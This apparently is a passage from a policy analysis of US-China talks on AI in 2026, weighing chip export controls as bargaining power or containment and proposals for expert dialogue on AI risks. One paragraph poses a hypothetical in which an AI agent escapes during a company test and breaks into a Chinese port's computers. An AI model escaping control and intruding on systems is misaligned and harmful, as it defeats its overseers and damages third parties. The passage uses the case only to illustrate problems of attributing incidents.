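| Shenzhen, November 2026 | US had restricted remote access to chips three days earlier | That AI should stay under human control, in general terms |

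The best evidence that controls create bargaining power comes from trade. At the Washington summit, the two presidents extended their trade truce to 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Both governments have also suspended some of their restrictions on each other's companies until about the same date. Each government clearly thinks the other's controls are worth bargaining over. They have obtained relief from each other's controls and tariffs, but neither has publicly given up a military use of AI in return.

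Washington may also be offering chips that Beijing doesn't much want. Bessent complained of a "paucity of orders" for the H200, the most advanced chip that China can buy under licence, and attributed it to China's wish to build its own chips. A promise to sell more H200s would probably not persuade China to show much restraint. An offer of Nvidia's best chips might, but Trump has not made one.

A technological lead could give the United States bargaining power even if it did not offer to relax controls. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official quoted by MacCarthy and Schonander, wants tighter controls to keep America's lead as large as possible. He also wants AI safety agreements that would place "some constraints on China's development of AI" and "modest constraints" on American AI. He would keep export controls out of the dialogue, so under his plan China would have to accept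 limits without gaining better access to chips. China might agree if it were frightened enough of what American models could do.

The Mythos episode is the closest test of this idea. China agreed to talks about five weeks after Anthropic announced a model that no Chinese institution was allowed to use. Being denied access may have made Beijing more willing to talk. But the model's ability to find software flaws would have worried Chinese officials even if they had been given access, so the timing doesn't show how much the denial itself mattered.

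### Controls as containment

If the United States proposed a ban on training runs above 10²⁶ operations, American companies would already have models above that limit, while Chinese companies, with fewer chips, would have to stop before they caught up. The US government might sincerely want the ban for safety reasons, but a Chinese official who had spent four years dealing with chip controls would have good reason to doubt that motive.

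Chinese scholars express versions of this worry. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wrote during the Beijing summit that China would not accept "being folded passively into" rules on risk and compliance that the United States had defined alone. She also warned that "AI security should not become an all-purpose justification for securitizing civilian AI", or for restricting open-source models, cloud services and the movement of researchers. Cai still favours cooperation if it is reciprocal and confined to high-risk problems such as cyberattacks and AI in nuclear command. She believes that both countries may become less secure as each tries harder to gain security through technological advantage.

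Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University calls a "sweeping cooperation framework" between the two countries "unrealistic". She would start with "narrow, issue-specific areas where interests overlap", such as methods of evaluating AI safety and ways to communicate about incidents. Her colleague Sun Chenghao has a more ambitious plan, which would extend the 2024 nuclear statement to Britain, France and Russia. He thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command is unrealistic, so he would have China and the United States work out "red lines" for its use.

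aisafetychina, which collected and translated these comments, cautions that they do not represent government policy. Officials have made similar complaints, though. On 16 November a journalist asked the foreign ministry about an agreement on AI supply chains that the United States had signed with nine other countries. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, replied that nobody should draw ideological lines in AI or form closed and exclusive circles, according to China News Service.

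Washington announced its limits on remote access to chips that same day. When Trump arrived for the Shenzhen meeting, Xi met him at the airport, which, according to Ng, he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. This is weak evidence that Xi didn't mind the controls and that such measures don't drive China away from talks, because he was also hosting a large regional summit and wanted it to succeed.

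The containment argument is stronger as an explanation of what the meetings produced. Both governments have confirmed a dialogue, a channel and some broad principles, but nothing that would stop either military from using a particular system. Distrust caused by the controls could explain this, but a simpler possibility is that neither government wants limits on a technology its armed forces are rushing to adopt. American officials resisted binding rules on autonomous weapons in Geneva, where Chinese chip purchases were not at issue.

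### Keeping controls off the agenda

MacCarthy and Schonander propose regular meetings of technical experts from both governments instead of negotiations. The experts would compare their methods for dealing with a short list of dangers, which might include cyberattacks, errors that damage critical infrastructure, and help with making biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Neither side would adopt a safety measure in exchange for something the other did. They call this approach "parallel", a term borrowed from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank.

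Under this plan the experts would not discuss export controls, China's access to American models, or pressure on China to stop publishing its models' weights. MacCarthy and Schonander reject a trade in which China would restrict its open models in return for better chips. They also consider it too early for industry analyst Paul Triolo's proposal that the two governments define red lines for cyber operations, model theft and "autonomous military escalation".

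The modest exchange needs no inspectors, and the experts could help both countries even if their governments never agreed on a limit. The 2024 nuclear statement suggests that two governments can announce the same restraint without bargaining over it.

However, China would have to agree to leave export controls out of the talks, which it did not do in Geneva. The controls also affect the technical work. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to two of its models. It later lifted the restriction on one, but in July it still limited the more capable model, Mythos 5, to approved American users. American experts might be able to tell Chinese colleagues how they had tested Mythos 5, but could hardly let them repeat the tests.

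The plan also leaves out much of what arms control is supposed to do. MacCarthy and Schonander say that the goal should not be arms control, and their list omits the use of AI to choose targets. They hope that gradually building trust might eventually allow the two sides to discuss red lines. This seems plausible for nuclear weapons, where each government already had its own reasons for restraint, but less so for drones.

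### Who attends and what they can say

Civil-military integration makes it harder to decide which officials should discuss AI. In 2026 economic officials have led most of the publicly reported talks. This is convenient for trading tariffs and licences, but Treasury Secretary Bessent has no command over the military and does not write the export rules, which belong to the Commerce Department. After the Shenzhen summit he played down his previously stated differences with the commerce secretary over chips. Chinese negotiators could reasonably question whether he can make promises about American drones.

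China might send someone with broader authority. MacCarthy and Schonander report a rumour that it was considering Cai Qi, one of the Communist Party's most senior leaders, for the first meeting of the dialogue. Cai attended Xi's talks at the White House in September, along with He Lifeng and the foreign minister. Such an official could speak for both the ministries and the Party, but Triolo warns that this helps only if experts on AI, cyber operations and intelligence come too.

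The two governments have tried to separate civilian and military matters. Besides the AI channel, they agreed in Washington to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). This separation works for a collision between two warships, but less well for the kind of accident Xiao has warned about, in which one country mistakes a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack.

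In a hypothetical case, an AI agent escapes during an American company's test and breaks into the computers of a Chinese port. Washington uses the AI channel to say this was an accident. Beijing knows the same company supplies the Pentagon's classified networks, so it asks who ordered the test and what the agent was looking for. American officials may not be allowed to answer if the company was working for the Pentagon. If it was working for a shipping firm, they can say so, but Beijing has little reason to believe them.

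Integration also makes ordinary safety information sensitive. The errors that MacCarthy and Schonander want experts to discuss include invented facts, defective code and mistaken recommendations. A frank American account of these faults would help Chinese hospitals avoid them, but the PLA would also learn from it where the Pentagon's planning tools are likely to fail, since the Pentagon uses versions of the same models. The exchange would also be uneven, because Americans need no permission to download and test many of the Chinese models that the PLA uses.

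The American position is also inconsistent. Washington justifies controls on all of China partly by arguing that it cannot tell civilian buyers from military ones, but a dialogue confined to civilian AI would require it to make that distinction. Talks about keeping dangerous models from terrorists and criminals avoid this problem, because both governments want to do so regardless of who built the models. This may be why Bessent began with that subject in May. Because such talks don't require separating civilian from military AI, they are the easiest to hold and the least likely to restrain either country's military.

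### What would settle the dispute

Five meetings in two and a half years are too few to show how access controls affect the talks, especially since summits, elections and tariffs affected them too. The next few months should provide better evidence. Trump and Xi expect to meet in Miami in mid-December, the trade truce ends on 10 January, and some data centres will need licences to keep serving Chinese customers after 17 February.

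Suppose Washington lets its suspended restrictions return in January. If Beijing then cancels a session on AI, citing the controls, but continues to discuss farm trade and drugs, the containment argument will look much stronger. If it offers a specific limit on military AI in return for relief, the controls will have proved useful as bargaining power. If experts keep meeting and exchanging test methods despite the restrictions, MacCarthy and Schonander will have been right that the two subjects can be kept apart.

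Washington could also test the bargaining argument directly by offering a small concession that it could easily withdraw. For example, it could license better chips for a few named Chinese hospitals if Beijing publicly confirmed Bessent's broadest version of the Shenzhen understanding, that humans take part in every military decision involving AI. A refusal would not be conclusive, since the PLA might object to the rule whatever Washington offered. Washington could then make the same offer for the narrow version, which covers only the launch of major operations. If Beijing accepted only the narrow rule, the obstacle to the broad one would probably be the military value of AI. If it refused both, distrust of American motives would be a more likely explanation, because the narrow rule would barely constrain the PLA.
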